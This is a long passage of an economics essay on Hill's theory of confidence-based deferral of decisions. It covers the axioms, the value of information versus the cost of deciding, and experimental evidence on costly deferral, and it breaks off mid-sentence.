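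**Strong Expansion** concerns choices from combined menus. In its usual form, if a person chooses f over g and g over h when deferring is free, she must choose f when all three are on offer. Hill objects with an example in which h is an investor's current portfolio, g adds a $500 financial product bought on credit, and f adds two such products. She may find it easy to choose g over h, and f over g. With all three on offer, she is considering up to $1,000 of credit and might reasonably want to defer, since a hundred such steps would commit her to $50,000 of credit.

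Strong Expansion lets her defer from the larger menu unless the price is not motivating for the two smaller choices and she is willing to choose from all three at that price. If she does choose, f has to be among the acts she accepts. She may therefore decline to decide where the usual condition would force her to, but her choices can't form a cycle. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in a wider family of preferences. Requiring a weak form of transitivity makes the decision maker less ready to conclude that one option is better than another, while requiring completeness makes her more ready to do so.

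Under the standard **independence** axiom, diluting every act on a menu with the same third act does not change the choice. Hill requires this only when the person decides rather than defers. If the head releases the update in the trial and also decides about the full release, she must release it there too, but she may defer on the full release. Without the restriction, someone who chooses from a menu when deferring costs $100 could not defer from any version of it, even for free. Together with the other axioms, this would make her an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who never defers. The restricted axiom also implies that the price of deferring can affect whether she chooses, but never which act she picks.

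**Consistency** means that a decision maker who chooses for herself at one price of deferring also does so at any higher price. This seemingly uncontroversial condition excludes anyone who judges quality by price, such as a client who would not trust a £10 adviser with her savings but would hand them to one who charges £1,000.

The other six axioms are less controversial:

- Centering: every menu has a version with stakes so low that the decision maker chooses even when deferring is free.
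- Defer or Choose: she never does both.
- C-Decisiveness: she never defers among certain results, or among lotteries with known odds.
- Monotonicity: she prefers more money to less, accepts an act that is at least as good as its rival in every state, and treats menus with equally good results alike when deciding whether to defer.
- Continuity: a slight change in the menu or the price does not make her behaviour jump, except where she switches between choosing and deferring.
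- Richness: by diluting a menu suitably, one can raise the price at which she stops deferring as far as her range of such prices allows. A further clause covers lowering it.

By Hill's Theorem 1, a choice correspondence satisfies all ten axioms if and only if some utility function, centred confidence ranking, cautiousness coefficient and cost function together produce it through the three cases.

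The theorem also establishes that an observer could identify the confidence ranking uniquely from the choices. Utility and the cost of deciding are unique except for their common unit, so writing the results of a release as 200 and −600 instead of 100 and −300 doubles the head's cost of deciding to 60. The cautiousness coefficient is unique for every menu from which she would defer if deferring were free. On other menus the required level only has to be low enough for her to choose, and an observer cannot tell exactly where it lies from her behaviour.

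In principle, an observer could measure the 30 by raising the price until the head stopped deferring. The observer could also find out why two heads with the same beliefs and utilities behave differently. One may have a higher cautiousness coefficient, and so require more confidence, or a higher cost function, and so mind more when a given level of confidence is missing. Hill shows how to separate these explanations by comparing which prices are motivating for each head. But all this would require answers about an enormous range of imaginary menus, and only experiments can show whether real people satisfy the axioms.

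### At a price of 30

The head pays 29 to avoid relying on 0.8, but at a price of 30 she relies on it completely, even though she has learned nothing new. Hill's reason is that a person shouldn't decide on a hunch if she can defer, but if deferring is too expensive, she may as well use everything she believes.

In *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016), a decision maker who has to choose either "goes on hunches" or "respects confidence". An entrepreneur who follows her gut feeling goes on hunches, and so does a general in the heat of battle. A doctor choosing a treatment, or a governor ruling on a nuclear plant, may want to respect confidence by using only the beliefs that are secure enough for the decision. Those beliefs do not single out an act, so the doctor and the governor need a further rule.

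The usual candidate is the worst-case rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility. The decision maker finds the lowest expected utility of each act across the set D(A) and picks the act for which it is highest:

max over f in A of (min over p in D(A) of E_p[u(f)]).

The lowest value of releasing the update is −20, at a probability of 0.7, and holding it back is worth 0. So when deferring costs 30, a head who respects confidence in this way holds the update back, whereas under Hill's main rule she would release it.

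Hill mentions that a decision maker who finds the drawbacks of deferring too great could instead use the largest set in the ranking that still yields a unanimous choice. For the update this is the 67% set, from 0.75 to 0.85, and the head releases. When the sets widen in every direction as confidence rises, as Hill assumes, this method always gives the same answer as the centre. The head can therefore defend her release as the choice backed by as much confidence as she has, which makes it seem less reckless.

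A decision maker can also compromise between caution and boldness. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes a generalised version of the economist Leonid Hurwicz's criterion, which values an act at α times its lowest expected utility plus (1 − α) times its highest, where α measures pessimism. Releasing the update is then worth 60 − 80α, so a head who uses this criterion goes ahead if her α is below 0.75.

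| Rule when deferring costs too much | Value of releasing | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centre (Hill's main rule) | 20 | Release |
| Largest set with a unanimous choice | 0 to 40 | Release |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.5 | 20 | Release |
| Hurwicz with α = 0.9 | −12 | Hold back |
| Worst case on 0.7 to 0.9 | −20 | Hold back |

Hill shows that the worst-case rule can lead to circular preferences, using an example with three acts and two states, s and t. Act f pays 500 for certain. Act g pays 4,100 in s and −2,000 in t. Act h pays 1,000 in s and nothing in t. The decision maker's best estimate of the probability of s is 0.6, but when she could lose 2,000, she considers any probability from 0.4 to 0.8. When she compares f with g, the worst case for g is 0.4 × 4,100 − 0.6 × 2,000 = 440, so she prefers f. When she compares g with h, the worst case for h is 400, so she prefers g. But when she compares h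 with f, no loss is possible, so she uses 0.6. Act h is then worth 600, and she prefers it to f.

The circle arises because h is judged by two different sets, depending on which act it is compared with. Hill removes it by attaching the stakes to each act instead of to the menu, so that h is always worth 600, f 500 and g 440. The head would still hold the update back, since releasing it could cost 300 whatever the alternative. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, is less troubled by such inconsistency. He argues that a choice meant to be robust inherently depends on its context and may legitimately break the standard conditions of consistent choice.

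So the circle is not a decisive objection to caution. Caution conflicts more basically with Hill's own axioms. Centering guarantees that every menu has a small version from which the decision maker chooses freely, and Independence then requires her to make the matching choice on the full menu whenever she decides there. A head who releases in the trial but holds back the full release when deferral costs 50 violates Independence. So does the governor with the urn, who takes the small bet but refuses one a thousand times larger, unless his refusal counts as a deferral.

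Anyone who finds the governor sensible has a reason to doubt that a forced choice with high stakes should match a free one with low stakes. In defence of the axiom, the utilities already reflect how bad a faulty release would be, so a head who adds more caution gives up an expected 20 by her own best estimate. Hill does not insist on his rule, and says that similar methods should yield theorems for the alternatives.

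The rule for when the head stops deferring could also be revised. In the main rule, the cost of deciding depends on the confidence she requires and not on how far short of it she falls. Suppose the cost is 15 at the 67% level, the highest at which she can still choose unanimously. If she requires just that level, she will pay nothing to defer, but if she requires slightly more, she will pay up to about 15. One of Hill's alternatives compares the price of deferring with the difference in cost between the level she requires and the highest level at which she could decide. This removes the jump, and a head who requires the 95% level would pay up to 30 − 15 = 15. This seems an improvement, since someone who narrowly misses the required confidence should presumably mind deciding less than someone who misses it widely.

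Another alternative replaces −u(−x) with the loss in utility from paying x on top of the results of the best act. With linear utility this loss is again x, so the replacement makes no difference to the update. It would make a difference for a company to which the fee would matter more after a loss of 300.

### Whether an ideal agent should pay for relief

Suppose the head pays 29 to hand the decision to a colleague who knows no more than she does. If the colleague releases the update, the company ends up with 71 or −329 instead of 100 or −300. If the colleague holds it back, the company ends up with −29 instead of 0. Whatever the colleague does, the head could have done it herself and kept the 29. All she gains is relief from having to decide, which she values at 30.

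For a person, that relief may be real. If she would lose a week's sleep over a release on thin evidence, a calculation that ignores this gets her interests wrong, and it is not irrational for her to give something up in order to sleep. But she should check that deferring brings the relief, since she may still lie awake over what her colleague will do.

Hill's 2018 paper defends confidence on stricter grounds. He argues that the tools for a task should suit the task, and that it seems "irresponsible" to rely entirely on hunches when many lives are at stake, if one can avoid it. He also answers the charge that anyone who departs from expected utility is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and 20 white ones. A cautious person might pay no more than $100,000 for a bet that pays $1 million on black, and ask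 at least $800,000 to sell it. For a bet that pays $1 on black, she might pay much more than 10 cents. Hill shows that nobody can use prices set by his approach to guarantee her a loss. One could still call the prices irrational by insisting that a rational person's buying and selling prices must be equal, or that her price per dollar at stake must never change with the stakes, but Hill sees no reason to accept either requirement.

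His argument supports the confidence ranking and the cautiousness coefficient, but it leaves out the cost of deciding. It gives the head a reason not to choose on weak evidence when she can avoid it, but doesn't establish how much she should pay to avoid it. An organisation might justify the fee by pointing to blame, which is a real reason for the head to pay but a poor one for the company. The head may lose her job if she releases a faulty update on her own authority, but may keep it if she followed the procedure for passing the decision on. For the company, the fee shifts the blame without making a faulty release any less likely.

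Hill requires the cost c to be strictly higher for larger sets, so it must be positive somewhere if the ranking has more than one set. An agent with no discomfort to avoid therefore cannot keep his rule and set c to zero. If it did so anyway, the second case would apply at every price, and the agent would always act on its best estimate, however little confidence it had in it. Anyone building such a rule into an AI system would need to justify the value of c by something other than discomfort. An agent that wants to be cautious without paying for relief can use the worst-case rule instead, and with the update it would hold back at no charge.

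## Telling lack of confidence from lack of information, and adding the two

If the head pays 20 to hand the release to her colleague, an observer who sees only the payment cannot tell why. She may want the colleague's tests, which are worth 46 to her, or she may want to avoid the discomfort of deciding, which is as bad for her as losing 30. Either reason alone would justify the payment. Hill separates them by asking how she would handle the same decision if much less depended on it.

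### The same decision at a hundredth of the size

Suppose a sound update now gains the company 1 and a faulty one loses it 3. The colleague's tests are as accurate as before and she acts on them in the same way, so every term in the calculation is a hundredth of its earlier value, and her tests are worth 0.46. A head who defers only for information will pay up to that amount. Shrinking the release further lowers the amount, but never to zero.

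Hill calls this property Deferral-Independence. If a decision maker defers from a menu A at some price x > 0, then for every version of A, such as a smaller release, she also defers at some price x′ > 0. In his example, someone who would pay to delegate a bet that could win or lose $1 million would also pay something to delegate a $10 bet on the same event. The $10 figure assumes linear utility. Otherwise, the smaller prize has to be the sum she values as highly as a 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 million.

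A head who defers only for lack of confidence can violate this condition. She defers on the full release whenever deferring costs less than 30, but for the small release she may need to consider only the probabilities from 0.78 to 0.82. At each of these, releasing is worth between 0.12 and 0.28, which is better than holding back. She therefore releases the update even when deferring is free.

An observer who sees this pattern can reject the pure information model, provided that deferring has no hidden cost. If explaining the update to the colleague takes trouble worth 1, a head who cares only about information would also decide for herself, because the colleague's knowledge is worth only 0.46. The trial release to a tenth of the customers is a better test, because the colleague's knowledge is worth 4.6 there, well above 1, yet a head who requires only the 50% level still decides for herself.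 The observer should also check that the colleague would test a small release as carefully as a large one.

The opposite pattern, in which the head pays something at every size the observer tries, is less conclusive. She may want information, or she may be too unsure to choose even when little is at stake. To tell which, the observer can replace the colleague with someone who has no tests and knows nothing that the head doesn't. She will pay this person nothing if she wants information, but as much as before if she wants relief from choosing. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports behaviour closer to wanting relief. People deferred important decisions more often, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit, unless one option was clearly better than the rest.

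### Paying for both

Many people who defer presumably have both reasons. In Hill's combined model, the decision maker still chooses for herself if some act wins unanimously. If none does, the value of deferring at price x is

VDₓ(A) = Σᵢ q(i) · max Eᵢ[u(h − x)] − (max E[u(h)] − c(D(A))) = VIₓ(A) + c(D(A))

The sum is what she expects if the other party decides and she pays x. The bracket is what she expects if she decides for herself, minus the discomfort of deciding. For the full release, the sum is 66 − x and the bracket is 20 − 30 = −10. The difference is 76 − x, so the discomfort raises her demand value from 46 to 76.

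The 46 and the 30 can simply be added because utility is linear in money. When utility is not linear, the demand value is the y that solves VI_y(A) + c(D(A)) = 0.

An observer who forgets the second term will overestimate the colleague's information. Even perfect tests are worth only 60 to the head, so if she offers 70, at least 10 of it must be for something else. The error is harder to spot when she offers less than 60. If her cost of deciding were 9, she would pay up to 55, and the observer would infer that she trusts the tests to be right 96% of the time instead of 90%. Hill warns that, for this reason, estimates of a delegate's information tend to be too high when they are based on what people pay to delegate.

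Relief can even make it attractive to pay for a worse decision. If the head's best estimate is 0.7, handing over to the colleague with the bonus of 250 loses the company 20 on average. But if the set she requires runs from 0.6 to 0.8, no act wins unanimously and deciding costs her 30, so she would pay up to 10 to hand over. (Here the first term of the formula uses the act that the colleague would really pick.)

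Hill suggests that if people buy relief along with information, advisers may face less pressure to be well informed, and that this might help explain the demand for horoscopes. The formula supports only part of this. Relief explains why a colleague who guesses has any customers, but it is worth 30 whoever takes over, so the tester can still charge 46 more than the guesser. For that pressure to weaken, clients would also have to be poor judges of who knows more, or find some advisers more reassuring than others.

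### Investors and their managers

Suppose an investor expects a manager's knowledge to earn her only $20 a year on her $10,000. The combined model implies that she will pay the extra $59 for an active fund if avoiding the discomfort of choosing for herself is worth more than $39 to her.

The $20 figure may be too high for many investors. Morningstar (2026) found that just over 40% of active funds survived and beat their average passive rival in the year to June 2026. *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that 75% trailed over ten years. Among funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies, only 5% succeeded over the decade.

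But investors tended to favour the better funds in 16 of the 20 categories that Morningstar examined. In those categories, results over ten years were better when weighted by the money in each fund than when every fund counted equally. In a few categories, including American real estate, an investor who picked at random from the cheapest fifth of active funds was more likely than not to beat the passive alternative. Some of what investors pay managers may therefore be a reasonable payment for information.

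For about $5 a year, an index fund would spare the investor the trouble of picking shares, so discomfort can justify the other $59 only if she is also too unsure to choose an index fund. Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny base their model in *Money Doctors* (2015) on that assumption. They cite estimates that the average mutual fund trails the market by 0.65% to 0.67% a year after fees, or up to $67 on $10,000. In some studies they cite, investors who also pay brokers and advisers trail it by 2%, or $200.

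In their model, an investor values a portfolio at its expected result minus a/2 times its variance, where a measures her anxiety about taking risk. When she invests alone, a is infinite, so she leaves her money in the bank. A manager she trusts lowers a, so she buys some shares and pays a fee for the reduced anxiety. If she expects shares to earn 4% a year more than the bank, moving $10,000 into them raises her expected earnings by $400 a year, for a fee of $64. She does worse than an index investor but better than she would have done alone.

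Gennaioli and colleagues also consider a version in which hiring a trusted manager adds a fixed amount to the client's utility, which resembles a cost of deciding. They prefer their main version because, with a fixed amount, clients would hire managers even for riskless investments, and riskier funds would not charge higher fees. The first objection does not apply to Hill, whose decision makers never defer when every option has a certain result. The second may not either, since riskier menus plausibly require more confidence and so have a higher cost of deciding.

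The two theories differ more clearly over what the manager does. Hill's manager uses better information to make the decision. In *Money Doctors*, managers have a strong incentive to pander to clients by selling them the fashionable investments they already want. Gennaioli and colleagues cite an audit study in which advisers steered people towards sectors that had recently done well. Clients who already know which sector they want are not paying to avoid that decision, so where pandering is common, it counts against the confidence explanation.

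### Refusing free advice

The combined model has a serious weakness because a head who is sure enough to choose never considers the value of information. She therefore releases the small update without the tests even if they are free, and gives up 0.46.

That loss is trivial, but the same thing happens when the stakes are larger. The head with a thousand past updates is confident enough to release the update, so she turns down free tests that are worth 46 and would catch nine in ten faulty updates. The head with only 60 past updates would pay up to 76 for the same tests.

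The rule checks her confidence in the wrong comparison. She is sure that releasing beats holding back, but the tests give her a third option, releasing only after a favourable verdict. Across the set from 0.78 to 0.82, free tests on the small release are worth between 0.40 and 0.52, so she is confident enough to accept them.

A simple repair is to count the value of information in every case and add the cost of deciding only if no act wins unanimously. The highest prices the heads would pay for the tests are then:

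| Decision | Hill's combined model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, 60 past updates | 76 | 76 |
| Full release, 1,000 past updates | 0 | 46 |
| Release at a hundredth of the size, 60 past updates | 0 | 0.46 |

The repair also makes one of the model's jumps smaller. When the cost of deciding is 15 at the 67% level, a head who requires exactly that level pays nothing for the tests in the original model, while one who requires slightly more pays up to about 61. In the repaired model, the jump is from 46 to about 61.

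In exchange, the model loses much of its formal basis. Centering fails, because a head who can have useful tests for free will take them however small the release. Every price above zero also becomes motivating, since there is always a release so small that she would accept the tests for free but not at that price. Hill's method of recovering the confidence ranking from behaviour relies on prices that are not motivating. Deferral-Independence now holds whenever the colleague knows anything useful, so an observer can now detect a lack of confidence by shrinking the decision only when the recipient knows nothing.

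Consistency and the restricted form of independence still hold. The losses seem worth accepting, particularly because Hill has axioms only for the pure confidence model and leaves the combined one to later research. Someone who wants to keep Hill's theorem could apply it to choices in which the recipient knows nothing, then add the value of information.

A more ambitious repair would also require confidence in the value of the information. The head would treat "let the tester decide" as another option and compare it with each act under every probability in D(A). For the full release, with a set from 0.7 to 0.9, deferring is best under every probability in the set at any price below 18, which is the value the tests add to a release at a probability of 0.9. Between 18 and 76, she would need another rule.

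This approach has a known problem, because Good's theorem covers only decision makers with a single probability. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example in which ten black and ten white marbles are divided in an unknown way between two urns, ten to each. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the toss, the probability of black is exactly one half, because any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other. The bet therefore has an expected value of 1.

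If a decision maker learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If she follows the worst-case rule, she would then decline the bet and get 0. She can foresee this, so she would pay up to 1 *not* to learn which urn it is. *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion (2023)* found that real people can also put a negative value on information if it removes a hedge of this kind.

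Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which allows any option that no other option beats under every probability in the set. They prove that under this rule a person may refuse free evidence but never has to. They propose that, at a minimum, no decision rule that uses sets of probabilities should require anyone to refuse free evidence. The combined model fails this standard because it requires a head who is sure enough to refuse.

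Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, goes further in defending free information. He argues that choosing to learn something changes what a person expects to believe later, which can change her present beliefs, so she should value the information using the beliefs she would hold once she had chosen to learn it. He proves that someone who values information this way, follows the worst-case rule and sticks to her plans will refuse information only if it displaces other information she expected to get.

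Hill's example is an investor in a drug company who expects to hear whether a new drug has performed at the regular level. The company offers to tell her whether the drug has performed badly. If she would get both reports, she never loses by accepting. If the second report replaces the first, she may reasonably decline. The tests on the small update do not replace anything, so this reason for declining does not apply to the head. Hill's proof does not cover the combined model, but there seems to be no reason to hold that model to a lower standard.

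### Measuring the cost of deciding

In the pure confidence model, the head stops deferring at a price of 30, which is her cost of deciding. With the tester she stops at 76, which combines the relief of not deciding with the value she puts on the tests. The cleanest way for an observer to separate the two is to offer her first a recipient who knows nothing and then the tester. The first offer gives 30 for the relief, and the difference between the offers gives 46 for the tests, so the observer doesn't need to know how accurate she thinks the tests are. This works only if she believes the first recipient knows nothing and gets the same relief from deferring to either.

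Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, used a related design in which people could postpone a choice at a small cost. But someone may also postpone because she wants to keep her options open. *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility* shows how hard it is to separate this motive from indecisiveness. Under the usual independence and continuity assumptions, if a person leaves her options open whenever she is in doubt, even the slightest indecisiveness makes her behave as if she valued flexibility. Handing the decision to someone else avoids this problem because the head then has no options to keep open.

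If the head makes a decision herself even when deferring is free, the observer can learn nothing about it from prices. The observer can learn more by gradually enlarging the decision. As the release grows from a tenth of the customers to all of them, the head begins to defer at some size. Just above that size, she requires slightly more than the 67% level, which is the most confidence at which she can still choose unanimously. She stops deferring there when the price reaches just over 15, which is her cost of deciding at that level.

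### Caution or discomfort

Two heads may both stop deferring at 40 for different reasons. One is more cautious than the original head and requires the 99% level, where the cost of deciding is 40. The other requires the usual 95% but finds deciding a third more unpleasant at every level. Hill's comparative statics, which compare how different people behave as prices and menus vary, can tell the two cases apart. He compares people with the same utilities and confidence ranking, and the simplest case is one where the recipient knows nothing.

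Suppose the heads also face a second release, on which each can choose unanimously up to the 97% level. Their costs of deciding at that level are 35, 35 and 47.

| | Level required for the update | Stops deferring on the update at | Prices motivating for the update | Prices motivating for the second release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original head | 95% | 30 | Above 15 | Above 35 |
| More cautious head | 99% | 40 | Above 15 | Above 35 |
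| Head with a higher cost | 95% | 40 | Above 20 | Above 47 |

Hill calls one person more decision averse than another if she defers whenever the other does. That comparison depends on the required confidence and the cost together, so it cannot explain why both new heads pay 40.

To compare costs alone, the observer checks which prices for deferring are motivating. A price of 18 can lead the original head and the cautious head to decide on some version of the update that they would defer for free. It cannot lead the third head to do this, so Hill calls her less cost motivated. He proves that one person is less cost motivated than another exactly when the first person's cost of deciding is at least as high as the second's at every level of confidence.

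To compare how cautious the heads are, the observer measures each one against her own motivating prices instead of in money. The original head stops deferring on the update at 30, below the 35 at which prices become motivating for the second release. The third head also stops below her own threshold, at 40 against 47. The cautious head stops at 40, above her threshold of 35, so she must require more than the 97% level of confidence for the update. By repeating this comparison across menus, the observer can find out whether one head consistently requires more confidence than another.

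A head can be less cautious than a colleague and still be more decision averse, if her dislike of deciding is strong enough. An employer who wants her to decide more often might promise not to blame her for a faulty release. With a head who defers out of caution, the employer would need to discuss how much evidence a release requires.

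## What people do when deferring has a small price

Hill's cost of deciding is psychological, so only experiments can show whether people have such a cost. Few experimenters try to measure it. Most test whether people put off choices they find hard, and some charge people a small fee to do so.

### Conflict between options

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, proposed that people defer more often when the options conflict, meaning that each is better than the other in some respect. They found more deferral with two conflicting options than with a single option, or with two options of which one was plainly better. Someone who always takes the most valuable option would not behave this way, because an encyclopedia worth buying on its own is still worth buying when a second one is available.

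In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023) reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. Some replications repeated the original studies, and others tested the same idea in new ways. The results cast doubt on both of Tversky and Shafir's comparisons and on a later finding that difficult trade-offs lead to more deferral than easy ones.

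The replications tested particular ways of causing deferral, such as adding a competing option or making a trade-off harder. They don't show that people always choose when they could defer, or whether those who do defer are unable to rank the options. But theorists can no longer treat the 1992 studies as settled evidence of that inability.

### Five headsets

In their headset experiments, Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. Deferring cost a winner £1 or £0.50. The five headsets had similar prices but different strengths. For example, some were basic models from well-known brands, while the only wireless one came from a less familiar brand. Every participant saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. The analysis covers 161 people from an experiment in 2013–14 and 121 from another in 2018.

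Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 54 (35%) did so at least once. Those 54 deferred at nearly half of the menus on average, and eight of them deferred at every menu or all but one or two.

These figures leave out 58 people in the 2013 experiment who deferred when the menu contained a single headset. They made up about 39% of the people who were free to defer and had passed the comprehension quiz. They risked £1 to put off a choice with only one possible answer, so the experimenters could not tell why they deferred on other menus. Some may have misunderstood the fee, and others may put off decisions whatever is on the menu. The 2018 experiment had no single-headset menus, so its deferrers may include similar people. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that their main results are statistically stronger when they include the 58 people.

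The fee was also smaller on average than its stated amount, because a participant paid it only if she won a headset, a one-in-four chance, and the computer drew a menu on which she had deferred. In 2018, the average cost was about half a penny per deferral, or 12.5p for deferring at all 26 menus. By contrast, she faced any discomfort or effort of choosing at every menu where she didn't defer. Someone who deferred throughout had to compare headsets only once, at the end. So the experiment shows that some people will pay a tiny amount to avoid choosing, but not how much more they would have paid, or whether they were unsure or merely saving effort.

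In the 2013 experiment, people knew they could try the headsets on the drawn menu before making a final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more about the headsets. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in four chance that trying them will reveal that another headset is worth £4 more to her than the one she would pick now. Waiting is then worth £1 to her, the same as the fee, even if she doesn't mind deciding.

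In the 2018 study, participants could not try the headsets and received no new information before the final choice. This largely rules out paying for information, but a participant might still expect to learn something by thinking. If she sees a one in four chance of realising that another headset is worth £2 more to her, that justifies a fee of up to 50p. This motive seems less likely, though, because participants made the final choice in the same session.

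People deferred about as often in 2018 as in 2013. When the experimenters removed the chance to try the headsets, they also halved the fee, and the two changes may have cancelled out. The similar rates therefore don't show that the chance to try the headsets was worthless.

### Are free choices more consistent?

Costa-Gomes and colleagues mainly asked whether people contradict themselves less when they can defer. A person contradicts herself if she chooses headset A from one menu and headset B from another, when both menus include both headsets. The table combines the two experiments.

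| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| People with no contradictions | 57% | 71% |
| Average number of choices to discard before the rest are consistent | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| People with no contradictions, less the share expected from random choosers | 57% | 61% |
| No contradictions among the most decisive third | 70% | 72% |
| No contradictions among the most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

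The first row exaggerates the benefit of being free to defer, because people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the experimenters simulated people who choose at random from the same menus, and subtracted the share who would look consistent by luck. This reduces the gap between the groups from 14 percentage points to 4.

The last two rows are based on a questionnaire in which people rated statements such as "I delay deciding". Among those who had to choose, indecisive people contradicted themselves more often than decisive people. The number of choices they made can't explain this difference, because everyone in that group chose from all 26 menus. The difference fits the idea that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will choose inconsistently. People who deferred at least once scored higher on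 indecisiveness than those who never did, 0.44 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People who had to choose became more consistent with practice. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, and the 14-point gap shrank to 8 points when the experimenters excluded the first five menus.

Later work gives the finding mixed support. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups in a further experiment with pairs of lotteries. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, again compared free with forced choices between riskless options, but let people select several options from a menu. The free choices were more consistent.

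### Postponing a choice between lotteries

Danan and Ziegelmeyer had tested costly postponement earlier, in an experiment described in Danan's *Dissertation Abstract* (2005). Participants came to two sessions and chose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. In the first session, they could commit to either option or postpone the choice to the second. Committing at once earned them a small bonus, so someone who found the options equally good had no reason to postpone.

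Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that people's preferences are "significantly incomplete". In their earlier paper *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), two thirds of the participants whose choices fitted the underlying theory showed some incompleteness, and the average on the experimenters' measure was about 17%. But the second session was a week after the first, and a person's need for money can change in that time, so some participants may have postponed to keep their options open.

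In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) removed the week's delay. They presented 308 people in St Andrews and Bonn with 15 menus of lotteries, five times each, and paid them for one of the 75 decisions, drawn at random. Anyone who had deferred that decision had to choose from the menu at the end and lost 0.50 pounds or euros. Participants learned nothing new about the lotteries in the meantime. They also had to stay for at least an hour, so deferring did not let them leave before then.

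Participants deferred in only about 2% of their decisions, though 27% did so at least once. Most of the choices were easy for them. On one menu, one of the two lotteries was better regardless of a person's attitude to risk, and people deferred 0.8% of the time. They deferred 3.8% of the time on a harder menu, where the two lotteries had equal average prizes but different risks. The difference is small, but it is in the direction Tversky and Shafir would have expected, and the participants had money at stake.

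With practice, people became more consistent but no less likely to defer. The share of participants whose decisions matched those of someone maximising a fixed utility rose from 34% in the first round of 15 menus to 57.5% in the last. In every round, 15% or 16% deferred at least once.

Hill's main theory predicts no deferral in these lottery experiments, because the participants knew the odds. Those who deferred seem to have been either unsure how much risk they liked or unwilling to work it out. Hill's model of confidence in preferences is a better fit for those who were unsure.

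### Bets with unknown odds

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, come closer to the subject of Hill's theory. Participants could choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with the same two prizes but unknown odds, or let a random device choose for them. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of them used the device more than once, in patterns that theories that assume complete preferences can't explain. In a follow-up experiment, about half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for the device, and about a third always were.

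A random device provides no information. The people who refused to pay for it fit Bewley's unanimity rule, which assigns no value to avoiding a choice. Those who always paid may have had a cost of deciding in Hill's sense, but they may also have liked randomising for its own sake or used it to hedge against the unknown odds.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) designed a mechanism to separate such motives. They report that even flexible theories that assume complete preferences often can't explain choices that violate expected utility. They attribute deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and an inability to rank the options. So people who pay for a random device to choose aren't always paying for relief.

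### No best option, none good enough, or too many

Gerasimou turns the three obstacles to choosing that he lists into three models. In each of them, a person who does choose takes an option she ranks highest, so she never contradicts herself. The models differ in when she defers:

- **No best option.** She cannot compare every pair of options. She chooses an option if it is at least as good as each of the others on the menu, and defers if there is no such option.
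- **None good enough.** She can rank everything, but she has a fixed standard. She chooses the best option if it beats that standard, and defers if it doesn't.
- **Too many options.** She can rank everything, but each menu A has a complexity ψ(A), such as the number of options or the seconds needed to read about them. She defers if ψ(A) exceeds her limit n.

The first model resembles the unanimity rule, and Gerasimou shows that an extended version can produce Bewley's preferences. For the last model, he quotes a former shoe salesman whose employer taught him never to show a customer more than three pairs.

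Suppose three people are choosing between headsets that cost the same. Headset a is wired and from a good brand, b is wireless and from an unknown brand, and c is wireless and from a good brand. The first person cannot weigh brand against convenience. The second wants only a wireless headset from a good brand. The third prefers c to a and a to b, but can't cope with more than two headsets at once.

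| Menu | No best option | None good enough | Too many options |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Chooses a | Defers | Chooses a |
| a, b | Defers | Defers | Chooses a |
| a, b, c | Chooses c | Chooses c | Defers |

Someone who can't compare a with b and someone who can't cope with more than one headset would both choose a from the first menu and defer on the second. The bottom row is needed to tell them apart, because adding c gives the person who couldn't compare a clear best option but makes the overloaded person's problem worse.

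Some sets of choices fit more than one model. Gerasimou gives an example with four options, w, x, y and z. A person accepts any of them on its own, picks w over x and y over z, and defers on every other menu. She may be unable to make the other comparisons, or she may find the other menus too complex. But an observer who knows that she has no best option can tell indecision from indifference. When two options are on the menu together, she never chooses either if she cannot compare them, but if she finds them equally good, she is willing to take one whenever she is willing to take the other.

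Having too many options does not explain deferral well in the headset and lottery experiments. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no relation between menu size and the probability of deferral. In the lottery experiment, people deferred on 0.8% and 1.6% of the occasions when they saw four lotteries, less often than when they saw the harder pair. Four or five options are few, though, and the result might be different in a shop with fifty.

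The possibility that no option met participants' standards doesn't explain the deferrals either. Participants who deferred still had to choose from the same menu if that menu counted, so deferring could not help them avoid a headset they disliked.

That leaves the model in which people defer when no option is best. It fits 81% of the participants who deferred better than ordinary utility maximisation does, and it explains every decision made by 30% of them. But ordinary utility maximisation is easy to beat, since it cannot explain any costly deferral. The choices of individual participants are more persuasive. One participant chose headset v from a menu with w and y, and headset z from another menu with w and y. The participant deferred when offered v and z together, as Schelling did in the bookshop, and deferred again when all four were on the menu.

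### Expecting to regret the choice

Schelling's behaviour has another possible explanation, which doesn't need incomplete preferences. Buturak and Evren (2016), in *Choice Overload and Asymmetric Regret*, suppose that a person is unsure what she will turn out to like, and expects to regret a choice if another option would have been better. She values an option p from menu A at

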